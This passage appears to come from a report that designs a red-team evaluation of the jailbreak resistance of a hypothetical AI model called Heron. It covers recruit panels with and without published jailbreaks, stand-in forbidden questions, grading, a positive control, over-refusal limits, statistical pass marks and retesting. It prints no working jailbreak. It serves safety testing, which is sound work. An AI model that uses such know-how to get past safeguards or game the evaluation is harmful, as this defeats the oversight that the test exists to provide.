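Asking 600 strangers to extract instructions for chemical weapons would be reckless, because some might succeed. The developer instead writes twenty questions about harmless chemicals and sets Heron's safeguards to treat them as forbidden. Clymer and colleagues mention this option but note that people may find the answers elsewhere. So an answer counts only if Heron wrote it and the recruit hadn't pasted it in first. The developer also has to use a few trusted experts to check that the safeguards work about as well on the stand-in questions as on the real ones. If they work better on the stand-ins, the test is too easy to pass.

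Recruits can submit an answer every five minutes and learn at once whether an automatic grader accepts it, which makes the test slightly stricter than real use. MLCommons warned that the grader in an early version of its jailbreak benchmark made too many errors for high-stakes decisions, and Heron's grader could have the same problem. Two chemists therefore review the grader's decisions and can overrule them. They read every accepted answer and each recruit's five highest-scoring rejected answers, where missed breaks are most likely to be. This means reading up to 3,000 rejected answers.

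As a positive control, another 60 recruits, split between the same two conditions, get an older version of Heron that about one in five similar people broke in a practice round. Nobody knows which version they have. At least six of the 60 must break it, or the main result doesn't count. A panel as capable as the one in the practice round would fall short of six only about 1% of the time.

**Over-refusal.** Scale Labs created the *FORTRESS* benchmark (2025) in response to what it describes as a common problem: developers often test over-refusal separately from jailbreaks, which hides the trade-off between them. For Heron, the firm collects one harmless chemistry question from each of 2,000 people, such as students, nurses and laboratory workers, and runs the questions on the same version that the recruits attack. The safeguards may block at most 12 questions that Heron would otherwise have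 answered. Staying within that limit supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that the safeguards block fewer than 1% of such questions.

**Pass mark.** Nobody among the 600 may break Heron. The table gives the 95% upper limit on the break rate for different results, including results that fail:

| Breaks found | Limit if they occur among all 600 | Limit if they occur in one group of 300 |
|---|---|---|
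| 0 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 2.6% |

The 0.5% limit applies to the average rate for a population in which half the people have help and half don't, not to either group alone. A clean result is compatible with unaided users never succeeding and aided users succeeding 1% of the time. To be 95% confident in both groups' limits at once, the developer has to raise each to about 1.2%. If most people who try to misuse Heron would look for a jailbreak online first, the developer should publish the aided group's limit most prominently.

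A fairly good model can easily fail this test. If one person in 1,000 could break Heron, which is well within the limit, there would be a 45% chance that at least one recruit would break it. If only one in 10,000 could, the chance of failing would fall to 6%. The developer should therefore wait to run the test until its practice rounds suggest that Heron is much harder to break than the claim requires. Wages alone for all 660 recruits would come to about $106,000, assuming $40 an hour.

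If the developer wants to be able to fix Heron and try again, it has to say so beforehand and use larger panels. Under the rule used for Heron's original claim, the first panel would need 736 people and the second 875. The firm publishes the results of every formal round, including failed ones, with the number of breaks in each group, the result of the positive control and the over-refusal rate. It keeps any working jailbreak confidential until the developer has patched it or 90 days have passed, after which it may describe the method in general terms.

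**Retesting.** As with Heron's original claim, the result lapses after 90 days or when the system changes. The result for aided users will probably go out of date sooner than the result for unaided users, because a good new jailbreak could raise the aided break rate from almost zero to almost 100% in a day without affecting people who never look for one. So a few experts try each new public jailbreak on Heron as it appears. If one works, the developer withdraws the claim about aided users until it has patched the jailbreak and 300 new recruits, given an updated collection of jailbreaks, have failed to break Heron.
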